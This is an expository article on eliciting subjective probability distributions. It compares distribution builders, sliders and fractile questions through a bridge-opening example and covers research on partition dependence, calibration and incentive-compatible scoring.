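# Eliciting subjective probability distributions: distribution builders, fractile questions and density sketching

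## What is being asked for, and how can an answer be judged?

A subjective probability distribution describes how one person spreads belief over the possible values of an uncertain quantity, such as next year's inflation, a candidate's share of the vote or the months until a bridge opens. Elicitation means getting the person to state that belief as probabilities others can use. Statisticians use these statements to set the prior distribution of a Bayesian model, which is the distribution the model starts from before any data arrive. Environmental modellers ask experts for them when measurements are missing, and survey researchers use them to learn how sure people are of what they expect. In a distribution builder, a person places a fixed number of balls, each worth the same probability, into bins that divide up the range. A person can also name values at stated probabilities, such as the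 month by which the bridge is as likely as not to have opened, or draw the distribution as a curve.

### One belief, shown four ways

A forecaster might be unsure when a bridge under construction will open. In this example, the forecaster's belief about the wait is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the bell curve. It has a median of 20 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 12 and 33 months. The wait cannot fall below zero, and long delays remain possible.

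This belief can be drawn as a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval. The curve rises steeply to a peak at about 15.6 months (the mode) and falls slowly to the right. Half the area lies on each side of 20 months (the median), and the long right tail pulls the mean up to about 22.7 months. The question "when do you expect it to open?" therefore has at least three defensible answers. A density makes it easy to see how many peaks the belief has and which way it is skewed. Probabilities are harder to read because the height of the curve, about 0.045 per month at the peak, is not a probability. To find the chance of an opening within two years, a reader has to judge an area by eye.

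The cumulative curve gives that chance directly. At each month it shows the probability that the bridge has opened by then, so it climbs from 0 towards 1, crossing 0.5 at 20 months and reaching about 0.64 at month 24. Reading the curve from a probability to a month gives a fractile, the value below which that share of the probability lies. The distribution's shape is harder to see, because a peak in the density appears only as a steeper stretch of the curve, and a second peak is easy to miss.

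A histogram divides the range into bins. With 100 balls and bins ten months wide, the forecaster would put about 8 balls in the first bin, 42 between 10 and 20 months, 29 between 20 and 30, then 13, 5 and 2, with 1 ball for everything beyond 60 months. Anyone can count balls, but the histogram loses detail within each bin. It doesn't show where the peak lies between 10 and 20 months, or how many of the 29 balls in the next bin fall before the two-year deadline.

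Finally, the forecaster can give a short list of fractiles: 14.3 months at 25%, 20 at 50%, 28.0 at 75% and 45.5 at 95%. The list makes it easy to see that half the probability lies between 14.3 and 28.0 months, and that there is a 5% chance of a wait beyond 45.5. Unlike the density or the cumulative curve, however, the list doesn't describe the whole belief, because many different cumulative curves pass through the same four points.

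Untrained people seem to like histograms best. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014) cites a 1987 study by Ibrekk and Morgan in which laypeople preferred histograms to eight roughly equivalent displays. But that preference concerns reading a distribution, which is a different task from stating one.

### Why the answer is hard to check

There is no obvious standard for checking a forecaster's answer, because nobody can observe the belief itself, and it may not have existed in finished form before the question was asked. Hullman (2016), in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, thinks it most likely that people construct a distribution when asked for one. If so, the way of asking helps form the belief, and two methods may produce different answers that each accurately reflect what the person thought while using that method.

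One old answer is to define belief by behaviour. If someone is offered enough bets at different odds, the ones they accept will reveal their probabilities. This works for someone who weighs odds and rewards consistently. But Hullman points to evidence that people sometimes give probabilities that break the rules of probability, and to doubts about whether they can balance chances against rewards as the theory requires.

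Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, faced this problem when they asked 500 people online what share of the popular vote Donald Trump would win in November 2020. They gave each person one of five question formats at random. The standard deviation of the average belief was about 5 percentage points under one format and about 18 under another. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the formats must have produced much of it. Leemann and colleagues accepted that they could not assess precision without knowing the true beliefs, and favoured the formats with narrower answers as more plausible, given how presidential elections usually go. Past elections are a reasonable guide to what a well-informed voter ought to believe, but they are weaker evidence of what these voters did believe, since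 a voter with no idea of the result should give a wide answer and a good method should record it.

### Four indirect tests

The simplest test of an interface is to have people use it to copy a distribution shown on the screen. The correct answer is known exactly, and the target can have any shape, including one with two peaks. But people don't have to do the hard part, which is working out what they believe, so the test measures only how well they can operate the interface. An interface could do very well on this test and still be poor at helping people express a half-formed belief.

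In a known-answer test, researchers show participants information and then ask for it back. Goldstein and Rothschild briefly showed each participant 100 numbers and asked what a new draw of 100 would look like. Leemann and colleagues adapted the idea, showing about 3,600 people the results of 100 imaginary local elections for about half a second each. The researchers choose the numbers, so they can work out what a good answer would be. Everyone in a group sees the same numbers, so different evidence cannot explain why their answers differ.

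Errors can still come from memory and attention. Only about 60% of respondents in the election study answered both attention questions correctly, and someone who was not watching never formed the belief being tested. The ranking of the formats was the same with the inattentive people included. A bad score by itself doesn't show whether the fault lies in what the person remembered or in how they expressed it. A good score might hide a faulty memory if the graphical interface repairs it, much as a spelling corrector hides poor spelling. Goldstein and Rothschild consider this possibility but doubt it, because the improvement in their data appeared across some ten measures. The test also differs from real use, since a forecaster thinking about a bridge has not just watched 100 bridges open. It may favor ball-and-bin methods, because participants who see 100 numbers and then place 100 balls report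 counts in the form they received them.

Researchers can also ask the same question again later and measure how closely the two answers agree, which is called test-retest reliability. This does not require knowing the truth, so it works for real beliefs. However, agreement does not prove accuracy, because the two answers would still match if a method always added five months to the forecaster's median. Agreement may also be high because people remember and repeat their first answer, or low because a forecaster has since read that the steel is late and should give a different one.

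The remaining test is to compare the forecast with the outcome. Suppose the bridge opens in month 38. That is very close to the forecaster's 90% fractile, so the forecaster gave a wait at least that long about one chance in ten. Events with those odds do happen, so a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the forecast. Over many questions, however, researchers can check calibration, for example by testing whether 80% ranges contain the truth about 80% of the time. There was already enough of this research for a comprehensive review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976).

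Checking calibration takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 80% ranges for 20 unrelated quantities should expect 16 of the ranges to contain the true value, but 14 or 18 would not be unusual. A forecaster could also be well calibrated while knowing little, by giving every bridge the same wide distribution, taken from the record of past bridges. Calibration is also hard to use for comparing methods, because a poor result may mean either that the method distorted the forecaster's belief or that it accurately recorded a belief that was too confident. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the forecaster thinks, though it may not matter to someone who only wants good forecasts.

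Most participants in the experiments above were paid online workers answering short questions. Tests with experts, the intended users of many of these methods, are scarcer. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) give practical reasons in *Prior knowledge elicitation*: building a statistical model can take weeks or months, the experts must learn an unfamiliar system, and their ways of working differ so much that a conclusive study would need a great many of them.

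### Error, noise and bias

When there is a right answer, the simplest way to score responses is the average absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between each answer and the correct value, ignoring its sign. If the forecaster's stated fractiles are all 25% too late, the median is 25 months instead of 20. The errors at the three quartiles are then about 3.6, 5 and 7 months, and their average is about 5.2 months. For a histogram, the error in each bin is the number of balls by which it is wrong.

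The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares two cumulative curves, F and G, and takes the largest vertical gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

D ranges from 0, when the curves coincide, to 1. In the late-running example, the gap is widest at about month 22, where the true curve is at 0.59 and the stated curve is at 0.41, so D is about 0.18.

An answer can score badly on one of these measures and well on another. Suppose the right answer is 10 balls in each of ten bins and a person enters 13, 7, 13, 7 and so on. Every bin is wrong by 3 balls, and the answer has five peaks although the belief is flat. Yet D is only 0.03, because each surplus cancels the next bin's shortfall in the cumulative total. A low Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is therefore poor evidence that an answer has the right shape. D and the bin-by-bin error can also fail to reflect how far a ball is from its correct bin. If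 the person misplaces one ball of the 100, both are the same whether it lands in the next bin or five bins away. An error measured in months, such as the error in the mean, does depend on that distance.

No single score separates noise, which is random error, from bias, which pushes answers in one direction. Imagine that five people all hold the bridge belief, with its median of 20 months, and state the median by each of two methods:

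| Method | Answers (months) | Average answer | Average absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 | 20 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| B | 23, 23, 24, 24, 24 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 13.2 |

The methods have the same average absolute error. But the errors under A are all noise and cancel out when answers are averaged, while those under B are nearly all bias, which asking more people would not remove. Mean squared error is exactly the square of the bias plus the variance of the answers, which gives 0 + 18 for A and about 12.96 + 0.24 for B. Someone pooling a large crowd should choose A, but someone with a single expert to question might well prefer B, particularly if the size of the bias is known and can be subtracted.

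Goldstein and Rothschild report the error of individual answers and also the error of the average answer, because the drop from one to the other reflects noise that averaging removed. Bias can affect the width of a distribution as well as its centre, and Leemann and colleagues found both kinds. When the true vote shares averaged about 67% and varied little, the typical ball-and-bin answer was centred near 60%, closer to an even split. Answers to their questions about fixed intervals mostly gave distributions that were too wide. Outside such experiments, noise is harder to isolate, because people who know different things hold different beliefs, so the spread of their answers is partly genuine disagreement.

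### Where the methods came from

Mikkola and colleagues trace this research to the 1960s and to Winkler, whose 1967 paper compared ways of questioning people to obtain prior distributions. The earliest use of bins that Goldstein and Rothschild could find is by Kabus in 1976. Kabus listed possible interest rates one year ahead, in quarter-point steps from 4% to 6.75%, and asked respondents to give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The respondents used poker chips, according to *Build your own distribution builders*, on the website Decision Science News.

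The roulette method also uses chips. An expert spreads them over a grid of equal bins, and the share of chips in each bin is the probability the expert gives it. Morris, Oakley and Crowe (2014), in *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts*, credit the method to Gore, who suggested it in 1987 in the newsletter of Britain's Medical Research Council. Their tool offers it alongside four other methods, and in their experience users tend to find it the easiest.

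The name "Distribution Builder" comes from a program designed to elicit preferences rather than beliefs. In *The Distribution Builder*, Sharpe, Goldstein and Blythe (2000) wanted to learn what risks investors would choose to take with their retirement income. An investor arranged 64 identical figures, one of which stood for the investor, in rows that represented levels of income. A meter showed the cost of each pattern, and the program accepted only patterns that used the whole budget. The finished pattern was a probability distribution showing which prospects the investor preferred among those the budget allowed. Much the same screen can collect beliefs if the budget is removed and people are asked what will happen. Goldstein and Rothschild used a simplified version this way.

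## How does a distribution builder work, and do its bins shape the answer?

The researcher chooses the distribution builder's range, bins and number of balls. Once the respondent has placed every ball, the researcher can use the histogram to calculate a mean, a fractile or the probability that the value falls within a given interval.

Suppose the researcher gives the bridge forecaster 20 balls and seven bins. The first six bins cover ten months each, and the last covers waits of more than 60 months. To match their lognormal belief exactly, the forecaster would have to place 1.7, 8.3, 5.8, 2.5, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3 balls. Because balls can't be split, the forecaster places 2, 8, 6, 3 and 1 in the first five bins and leaves the last two empty.

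### From balls to numbers

The simplest way to get a mean is to treat every ball as if it sat in the middle of its bin:

(2 × 5 + 8 × 15 + 6 × 25 + 3 × 35 + 1 × 45) / 20 = 21.5 months

The researcher finds a fractile by counting balls from the left. Ten balls lie below 20 months, so the median is 20. The 75% fractile is at the fifteenth ball, which is the fifth of the six balls between 20 and 30 months. If the balls are spread evenly within the bin, this fractile is 20 + 10 × 5/6, or about 28.3 months. The same method gives a middle 80% range of 10 to 36.7 months, close to the 10.5 to 38.0 months in the forecaster's belief.

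| Quantity | From the 20 balls | In the forecaster's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 25% fractile | 13.8 months | 14.3 months |
| Median | 20 months | 20 months |
| 75% fractile | 28.3 months | 28.0 months |
| 95% fractile | 40 months | 45.5 months |
| Chance of opening within two years | 62% | 64% |
| Chance of a wait over 50 months | 0% | 3.3% |

The three quartiles are within about half a month of the forecaster's own, but the right tail is too short, which also lowers the mean.

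Balls in the last bin would need a further assumption, because a bin with no upper edge has no middle. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, a study of survey questions, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) treated an open bin as twice as wide as the bin beside it. Under that rule, a ball in the bridge's last bin would count as 70 months. A researcher who thought waits might reach ten years could equally well count it as 90, which would add a month to the mean.

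### How fine an answer the balls allow

Each ball is worth 5 percentage points when there are 20 of them and 1 point when there are 100. The forecaster thinks there is about a 1.4% chance that the wait will exceed 60 months. With 20 balls, the forecaster has to enter that chance as either 0 or 5%. If the company building the bridge would owe a $10 million penalty for opening that late, the expected penalty is $140,000, but the figure calculated from the balls would be either zero or $500,000. With 100 balls, the forecaster could place one ball there, which gives $100,000. Even then, a chance of one in a thousand would have to be entered as either 0 or 1%. For a rare event that matters this much, asking about it separately is probably better than adding more balls.

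Rounding matters less in the middle of the range, but it still turns the forecaster's 12.6% for the bin from 30 to 40 months into 15%. With few balls, rounding can also create peaks that aren't in the forecaster's belief.

The remedy is to use more balls, but the respondent has to place every one. Placing a hundred is tedious unless one click can move several at once.

### What the format guarantees and what the designer decides

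Every completed answer adds up to 100%, and its parts are always consistent with each other. A forecaster can't give a higher chance to an opening within 20 months than to an opening within 30, because the balls that count towards the shorter wait also count towards the longer one. Surveys that ask people to type percentages don't guarantee this. In Becker and colleagues' American survey, 20 of the 1,301 people who finished submitted percentages that did not add up to 100, even though the survey had prompted them to correct the total.

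Software usually enforces the rule simply. In *distBuilder*, a free library for adding builders to online studies, André shows researchers how to display the number of balls left and disable the submit button until none remain.

However, the guarantee covers only the balls, and people can still place them in a way that contradicts their other beliefs. In one experiment in *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024), people predicted what percentage of survey respondents would choose a particular option, and also said which option would win. About 20% of those using a builder did not put most of their balls on the side of the option they said would win.

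The designer makes several decisions that can affect the answer. André's library has settings for the lowest and highest values and for the number of bins, balls and rows. The number of rows limits how many balls fit in one bin, which is easy to overlook because the setting looks like a matter of layout. With 20 balls and the default of ten rows, no bin can hold more than half the probability, so a forecaster who was 80% sure that the bridge would open in its second year could not express this. The designer can also fill the bins with a starting distribution, which saves clicks but gives people a pattern they may not bother to change.

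### The main variants

Decision Science News distinguishes two kinds of distribution builder. In the drag-and-drop kind, which Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe used in a 2008 publication, the respondent moves markers around the screen. In the balls-and-buckets kind, which André's library uses, each bin has a plus button that adds a ball and a minus button that removes one.

Delavande and Rohwedder (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities in Internet Surveys*, asked people about their future Social Security benefits. Respondents used plus and minus buttons to divide 20 balls among seven bins, a coarse format but quick enough to fit into a long survey. The roulette method needs no computer, and an interviewer sitting with the respondent can ask about any chip that looks out of place.

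All these versions require someone to choose the range in advance. If the bridge grid stopped at 30 months, about a fifth of the forecaster's probability would have to go in an open-ended last bin. Rothschild (2012), in *Expectations*, avoided the problem by first asking for a best guess. The program then drew nine bins centred on that guess, and the respondent divided 100 units of probability among them. If more than 50 units went into one bin, the program split that bin into smaller ones, so people who were very sure could still give a detailed answer.

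When people in Rothschild's data estimated calories, concert ticket prices and film receipts, the mean or median of their distributions tended to be higher than their best guess. These quantities have long right tails, so we would expect this if people used the bins to express the chance of a very high value. This suggests that they did more than pile probability symmetrically around the number they had just given, as people might when the bins are based on that number. The range still depends on the first guess, though, so someone whose guess is far off will get nine bins in the wrong place.

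### Why more bins attract more probability

Partition dependence is the tendency of stated probabilities to change when a researcher cuts the same range into different bins. According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, a typical person begins by giving every bin the same probability and then adjusts too little towards what they actually believe. A simple formula for this is

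s = λ × (k/n) + (1 − λ) × p

Here p is the probability the person believes some part of the range has, s is the probability they state for it, and k is the number of the n bins that cover it. The weight λ ranges from 0, for someone the bins don't affect, to 1, for someone who gives every bin an equal share whatever they believe.

The bridge forecaster believes there is a 20.9% chance of waiting more than 30 months. Suppose λ is 0.2. If the builder has three ten-month bins and a fourth for everything over 30 months, the stated chance of such a wait is 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 0.209, or 21.7%. With the seven bins used above, four of which cover waits over 30 months, the stated chance rises to 28.1%, even though the forecaster's belief hasn't changed.

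Rakow, O'Hagan and Buck (2006), in *Trial Roulette*, used poker chips to test whether bins shape the answer. In three studies, 121 people produced more than 700 distributions. The experimenters varied the number of chips (20 or 33), the number of bins covering a given range, and whether the width of a bin on paper matched its width in numbers. The number of bins had a systematic effect, but the number of chips and the look of the bins did not. In 77% of 52 comparisons between groups, people gave a region more probability when two or three bins covered it than when one did. They gave it less in only 4%.

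Rakow and colleagues also had people state distributions for the same quantity twice. Across 141 such pairs, the median correlation between the two sets of ten bins was .94. Answers can still shift when the correlation is this high. On a ten-bin grid for the bridge, a forecaster might place 2, 8, 6, 3 and 1 chips the first time and 1, 6, 8, 4 and 1 the second, leaving the other five bins empty both times. Those answers correlate at .93, but the median moves from 20 months to almost 24. The correlation also can't reveal partition dependence, which would affect both answers alike.

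### How large the effect can be

The roulette comparisons show how often extra bins raised a probability, and Becker and colleagues give a better idea of how much. They studied a question that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts to households, in which people type a percentage chance for each of ten ranges of inflation. As with placing balls, respondents must divide 100% among bins that somebody else has chosen. The standard ranges run from −12% to 12%, with an open bin at each end and narrower bins near zero. Becker and colleagues gave this scale to about 100 Americans and altered versions to twelve other groups of similar size.

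On the standard scale, people put a 13% probability on inflation between −2% and 2%. When the researchers divided that range more finely, adding four bins to the scale, the figure rose to 20%. Germany's central bank repeated the comparison with about 2,700 people, and the probability rose from 5.7% to 8.8%. In both countries, finer bins increased the probability of the same outcome by more than half. A central bank could easily misread such a result as a sign that households expected low and stable inflation.

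Changing the width of all the bins had an even clearer effect. Doubling the widths raised the standard deviation of the average person's forecast from 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points, and halving them lowered it to 1.8. This seems to be because people used about six bins regardless of their width. If the bridge forecaster behaved the same way, a researcher could make the forecast look twice as uncertain just by replacing ten-month bins with twenty-month ones.

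Moving the scale changed the answers too, but a pull towards equal shares cannot fully explain this. On the standard scale, five of the ten bins cover falling prices, and people put a total of 9.3% in them. That caps λ in the formula above at about 0.19, because a larger λ would by itself have put more than 9.3% in those bins. Becker and colleagues then moved the scale down by 12 points, so that nine of the ten bins covered falling prices. Even with λ at its cap, the total should have risen only to about 17%, but it rose to 36%.

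People may have taken the scale as a hint about what the researchers thought likely and reasonably changed their minds, or they may have been drawn to the middle of whatever scale they saw. The next survey questions help to decide between these explanations. Right after dividing up their percentages, people said whether they expected inflation or deflation and gave a single best forecast. If the scale had changed their minds, these answers should have moved too, but Becker and colleagues found no significant shift in either. Groups of 100 might hide a small shift, but the average forecast calculated from the bins had fallen by about six percentage points, and a shift that large would have been hard to miss. The bins seem to have changed what people reported much more than what they believed. The extreme scale also suited the period poorly, because inflation was about 7% and the only bin for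 any positive rate was the open one at the end.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes five studies in which the tendency towards equal shares was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, although even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Becker and colleagues, however, found little sign that education, financial literacy or knowing the central bank's inflation target made people less sensitive to the scale. Both findings can be right, since someone may understand finance well and still have no firm view about next year's inflation.

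How people divide up the possibilities can also affect their answers to questions without bins. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated experiments from 2003 in which Fox and Rottenstreich changed only the wording of a question, so that people divided the possibilities differently. Most of the original effects reappeared in a weaker form, and some did not reappear consistently.

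### Correcting for the bins

If the formula is right, a researcher can use the stated probabilities to recover the forecaster's original one. In the bridge example, two sets of bins produced answers of 21.7% and 28.1% for the same event, a difference of 6.4 points. The share of bins covering the event rose from 1/4 to 4/7, a difference of 0.321. Dividing 0.064 by 0.321 gives a λ of 0.2. Removing the pull from the first answer then gives (0.217 − 0.2 × 0.25) / 0.8, or 20.9%, the original probability.

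Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, based a correction on a model of this kind, in which a stated probability mixes support for the event with a prior belief that all the possibilities are equally likely. Suppose a forecaster answers two separate yes-or-no questions, about opening within 20 months and about opening within 30. Each question has two possible outcomes, so the pull toward equal probabilities adds λ/2 to both answers. Subtracting the first answer from the second cancels this amount and leaves the probability of an opening between 20 and 30 months, multiplied by 1 − λ.

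People who answer a long series of questions may also rely on their earlier answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) adds this effect to the model, treating each stated probability as a weighted average of the expert's underlying probability, a value implied by the partition and two anchors from previous responses. The paper then uses the model to estimate and remove the biases.

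Corrections like these depend on the pull having a stable size. The inflation experiment gives reason to doubt that it does, because no single λ could account for the results when the scale moved by 12 points. The corrections are probably safest when the bins already cover the belief reasonably well and the bias is modest.

The alternative is to choose better bins. Becker and colleagues recommend bins of equal width, since narrow ones collect extra probability, and a scale centred on each person's own forecast, much as in Rothschild's interface. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2025) tested centring in two large randomised experiments with households. Centring reduced inconsistent answers, the use of open bins and the number of answers with two peaks. Some of the gain in consistency is close to automatic, however. If people are drawn to the middle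 of a scale and the middle is set at each person's forecast, the balls will agree with the forecast even if neither represents the person's belief well. The drop in open-bin use is more convincing, because less of the answer then depends on a guess about how far the last bin extends.

Equal bins don't solve the problem for researchers who track a belief over time. If people are drawn to the centre of the scale, the distortion is larger the further their belief is from the centre, so subtracting last month's answer from this month's does not cancel it. Changing the bins partway through makes comparisons harder still. Becker and colleagues suggest giving half the sample the old scale and half the new one for a while, to measure how much the change of scale alone shifts the answers.

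### Builders against Sliders

Respondents can fill bins with balls, as in a distribution builder, or set each bin's probability with its own slider. Hu and Simmons compared the two methods in ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants. They found distribution builders more accurate overall, but results were mixed when the true distribution was right-skewed, with most values low and a tail stretching towards high ones.

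Most of the studies were memory tests. In one, described in the project's early poster, *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?*, 1,276 people saw fuel-economy figures for 50 cars and then tried to reproduce the distribution. The table gives the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (the largest vertical gap between the stated and true cumulative curves) in the five memory studies that used ordinary bins and the standard form of each interface. Lower numbers are better.

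| Study and true shape | Builder | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, right-skewed | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1, left-skewed | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1, symmetric | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 2, right-skewed | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 2, left-skewed | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 3, right-skewed | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 3, left-skewed | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 5, right-skewed | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 5, symmetric | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 6, right-skewed | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 6, left-skewed | 0.17 | 0.19 |

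The builder's advantage is fairly consistent but small. It reduces the largest gap between the respondent's cumulative curve and the true one by at most about three percentage points, leaving a gap of 15 to 21 points. Sliders did better on right-skewed shapes in the first two studies and slightly worse in the other three.

Hu and Simmons also compared people's bin-by-bin errors with the error of a flat answer, which gives every bin the same share. For the symmetric shape in the first study, the average error was 60% of the flat answer's error with a builder and 67% with Sliders. For the left-skewed shape in the second study, it was 96% with a builder and 107% with Sliders, so Sliders users would on average have scored better by ignoring the 50 numbers and filling every bin equally. The measure penalizes noisy answers, and a flat answer has no noise, so these results don't show that people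 remembered nothing. But one person's histogram is clearly a rough record of the numbers they saw, whichever interface they used.

Practice mattered about as much as the interface. In the third study, everyone used both interfaces, with a different set of numbers each time. Those who started with Sliders made clearly smaller errors when they moved to the builder. Those who started with the builder did about equally well with both, as though practice had made up for the weaker interface. A researcher who has to use Sliders could therefore make up much of the difference by giving participants a practice round first.

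The seventh study asked 1,564 people to judge weights, ages, temperatures and walking times. It gave them no list to remember, which avoided any advantage that memory tests may give to balls. When the right answer was near the middle of the range, builder users put 29.0% of their probability in the correct bin, compared with 26.5% for Sliders users. When it was near the low end, the figures were 33.0% and 31.9%, a difference that chance could explain.

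### Where people start

Hu and Simmons think the difference comes partly from the order in which people fill the bins. In a memory test with 1,183 people, 57% of those using Sliders without special instructions began with the lowest bin, compared with 42% of those using a builder. People who start at the bottom seem to put too much there before thinking about the rest. This would do little harm when most of the true values are low, which would explain why Sliders sometimes work well with right-skewed shapes.

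The tenth study tested the idea by reversing the Sliders, so that the highest values came first. In the usual order, the Sliders' Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.20 for a right-skewed shape and 0.22 for a left-skewed one, compared with 0.20 and 0.19 for the builder. After the reversal, the Sliders' distances were 0.23 for the right-skewed shape and 0.18 for the left-skewed one, so they now did worse on the right-skewed shape. Because nothing else about the controls had changed, this is good evidence that position on the screen matters.

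Two other explanations for the builder's advantage had less support. One is that placing balls one at a time takes effort, so builder users may think harder. If so, paying people to revise their answers should help Sliders users more, but when Hu and Simmons offered up to $1 for accuracy, errors fell by the same amount in both groups. The other is that the builder's upright columns help, but turning the Sliders upright to look more like columns of balls did not help.

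Hu and Simmons also tested telling people to start with the bin they thought most likely, and it made the answers worse. The average error per bin rose from 2.7 to 3.4 balls with the builder and from 3.0 to 3.6 with Sliders. The fullest bin in the true distribution held 22% of the values. People put an average of 26% in their own fullest bin without the instruction and 34% with it. People may overfill whichever bin they start with, in which case changing the starting point would only change which bin is too full.

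In the fourth study, Hu and Simmons used bins of unequal width to separate the true shape of a distribution from its shape on the screen. A symmetric set of fuel-economy figures can look right-skewed if a few wide bins cover the low values and narrower ones cover the high values. Whatever the true shape, sliders did slightly better than builders when the correct answer looked right-skewed on the screen, and slightly worse when it looked symmetric. None of the four differences was reliable on its own, but the overall pattern was unlikely to be due to chance.

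The same study varied both the bins and the interface. The true mean of the symmetric figures was 28 miles per gallon. With equal bins, the average mean was 26.1 for builder users and 25.5 for Sliders users. With unequal bins, which gave high values a larger share of the screen, the averages were 32.1 and 31.6. Changing the interface therefore moved the answer by about half a mile per gallon, while changing the bins moved it by about six. For the right-skewed figures, the unequal bins gave more room to low values instead, which happened to offset people's tendency to answer too high. Builder users averaged 22.1, when the correct mean was 22.2. A researcher who saw only that result would have concluded that the unequal bins were the better design.

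## What do fractile questions capture, and what do they leave open?

In a fractile question, the researcher names only probabilities, so there are no bins to distort the answer. The same questions work whether a bridge will take months or decades to build. But the answers give only a few points on the cumulative curve, and the researcher has to guess the rest.

### Bisection and tertiles

Few people can say offhand which month has a 25% chance of seeing the bridge open. The bisection method asks only for even splits. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes how a facilitator leads an expert through it. With the bridge forecaster, the steps would go like this:

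1. The facilitator asks for the shortest and longest feasible waits. The forecaster says 0 and 80 months.
2. The facilitator asks for the month that the bridge is equally likely to open before or after. The forecaster says 20, which is the median.
3. The facilitator asks the forecaster to suppose that the bridge opens within 20 months, and to split that period into two equally likely parts. The forecaster says 14.3 months, the lower quartile.
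4. The facilitator asks for the same split of the waits longer than 20 months. The forecaster says 28, the upper quartile.
5. The facilitator checks whether the forecaster finds all four intervals equally likely, and changes the answers if not.

The forecaster never has to put a number on a probability or know what a quartile is. If a split seems hard to judge, the facilitator can ask which side the forecaster would bet £10 on. The forecaster should be equally happy to bet on either side.

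The tertile method differs in the third and fourth steps. After giving the median, the expert divides the whole range into three equally likely parts. The bridge forecaster would divide it at 16.1 and 24.8 months. These points are closer to the median than the quartiles are, so they give more information about the middle of the forecaster's distribution and less about its tails.

In its version of the second step, Dstl's guide has the facilitator ask for the most likely value and record it as the median, to avoid confusing the expert. The two are the same for a symmetric belief, but the bridge forecaster's most likely wait is 15.6 months and the median is 20. This error would affect the later answers, because each one splits an interval that starts or ends at the supposed median. The forecaster would answer 12.0 and 24.4 months in the next two steps, so the recorded quartiles would be 12.0,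 15.6 and 24.4 instead of 14.3, 20 and 28.0. The final check should reveal the error, since the forecaster would find each of the upper two intervals more than twice as likely as each of the lower two.

Even a correctly worded question doesn't always produce a median. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, asked students in Turin for values that the truth was equally likely to fall above or below. They later asked which side each student would rather bet on. Someone who had given a true median should have had no preference, but in 42% of 433 cases the student picked a side. When those students adjusted their medians, 59% of the changes were towards the right answer and 32% were away from it. Asking about the bet takes little effort, and this result suggests facilitators should do it routinely.

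Quartiles seem to be harder to understand. Dstl tried the bisection method on four analysts, asking them to estimate the road distance between two football stadiums, and the analysts struggled at first to understand the quartile questions.

Dstl advises against asking for a mean and a standard deviation, even though these two numbers would completely specify a bell curve. It cites experiments in which people estimated the properties of samples of numbers they were shown. People judged medians and proportions well but variance poorly, and when a sample was highly skewed, their estimates of the mean drifted towards the median. They also struggled with extreme fractiles, such as the 1% and 99% points, which is why many procedures stop at the quartiles.

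### Asking the question the other way round

A fixed-value question names a value and asks for the probability that the outcome will be at or below it. The facilitator might ask how likely the bridge is to open within 12, 24 and 36 months, and the forecaster would answer 15%, 64% and 88%. These answers are points on the same cumulative curve as the quartiles. A perfectly consistent forecaster would describe the same belief in either format.

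If a contract has a two-year deadline, a fixed-value question directly gives the chance of meeting it, while quartiles of 20 and 28 months show only that the chance is between 50% and 75%. But the researcher has to know roughly where the forecaster's belief lies before choosing the values. Someone who asked about 5, 6 and 7 years would get answers of 98% or more and learn almost nothing about when the forecaster expects the bridge to open. The values can also act as hints, much as bins do.

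Dstl describes a hybrid method that avoids the most serious of these problems. The expert gives a range from L to U and a median m, and the facilitator asks for the probability below (2m + L)/3 and the probability above (2m + U)/3. With a range of 0 to 80 months and a median of 20, the forecaster would give a probability of about 21% below 13.3 months and about 8% above 40 months. The expert's median determines where the questions fall, although a badly chosen range would still move them.

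### Why honesty gets the best score

Researchers who pay for accuracy need a rule that makes the honest answer the most profitable one. For fractiles, the usual choice is the pinball loss. If the researcher asks for the fractile at probability p, the forecaster reports q and the outcome turns out to be x, the loss is

L = p × (x − q) if x is at or above q

L = (1 − p) × (q − x) if x is below q

For the 75% fractile, the penalty is 0.75 for each month the bridge opens after the reported date and 0.25 for each month it opens before. This favours reporting a later date, and the expected penalty is lowest at the date by which the respondent thinks the bridge has a 75% chance of opening.

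Suppose the forecaster considers reporting 24 months, which has a 64% chance of being too late. Raising the report slightly would increase the loss by 0.25 per month with probability 0.64 and reduce it by 0.75 per month with probability 0.36. The expected increase is 0.16 per month and the expected reduction is 0.27, so a higher report is better. At 28 months the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the expected increase and reduction are both 0.1875, and the forecaster has no reason to change the report.

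The general argument is just as short. If F is the forecaster's cumulative curve, raising q changes the expected loss at the rate

(1 − p) × F(q) − p × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − p

The expected loss falls as q rises towards the p fractile and increases beyond it, so it is smallest where F(q) = p. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) treats eliciting quantiles as the complement of the classical problem of eliciting probabilities for given events.

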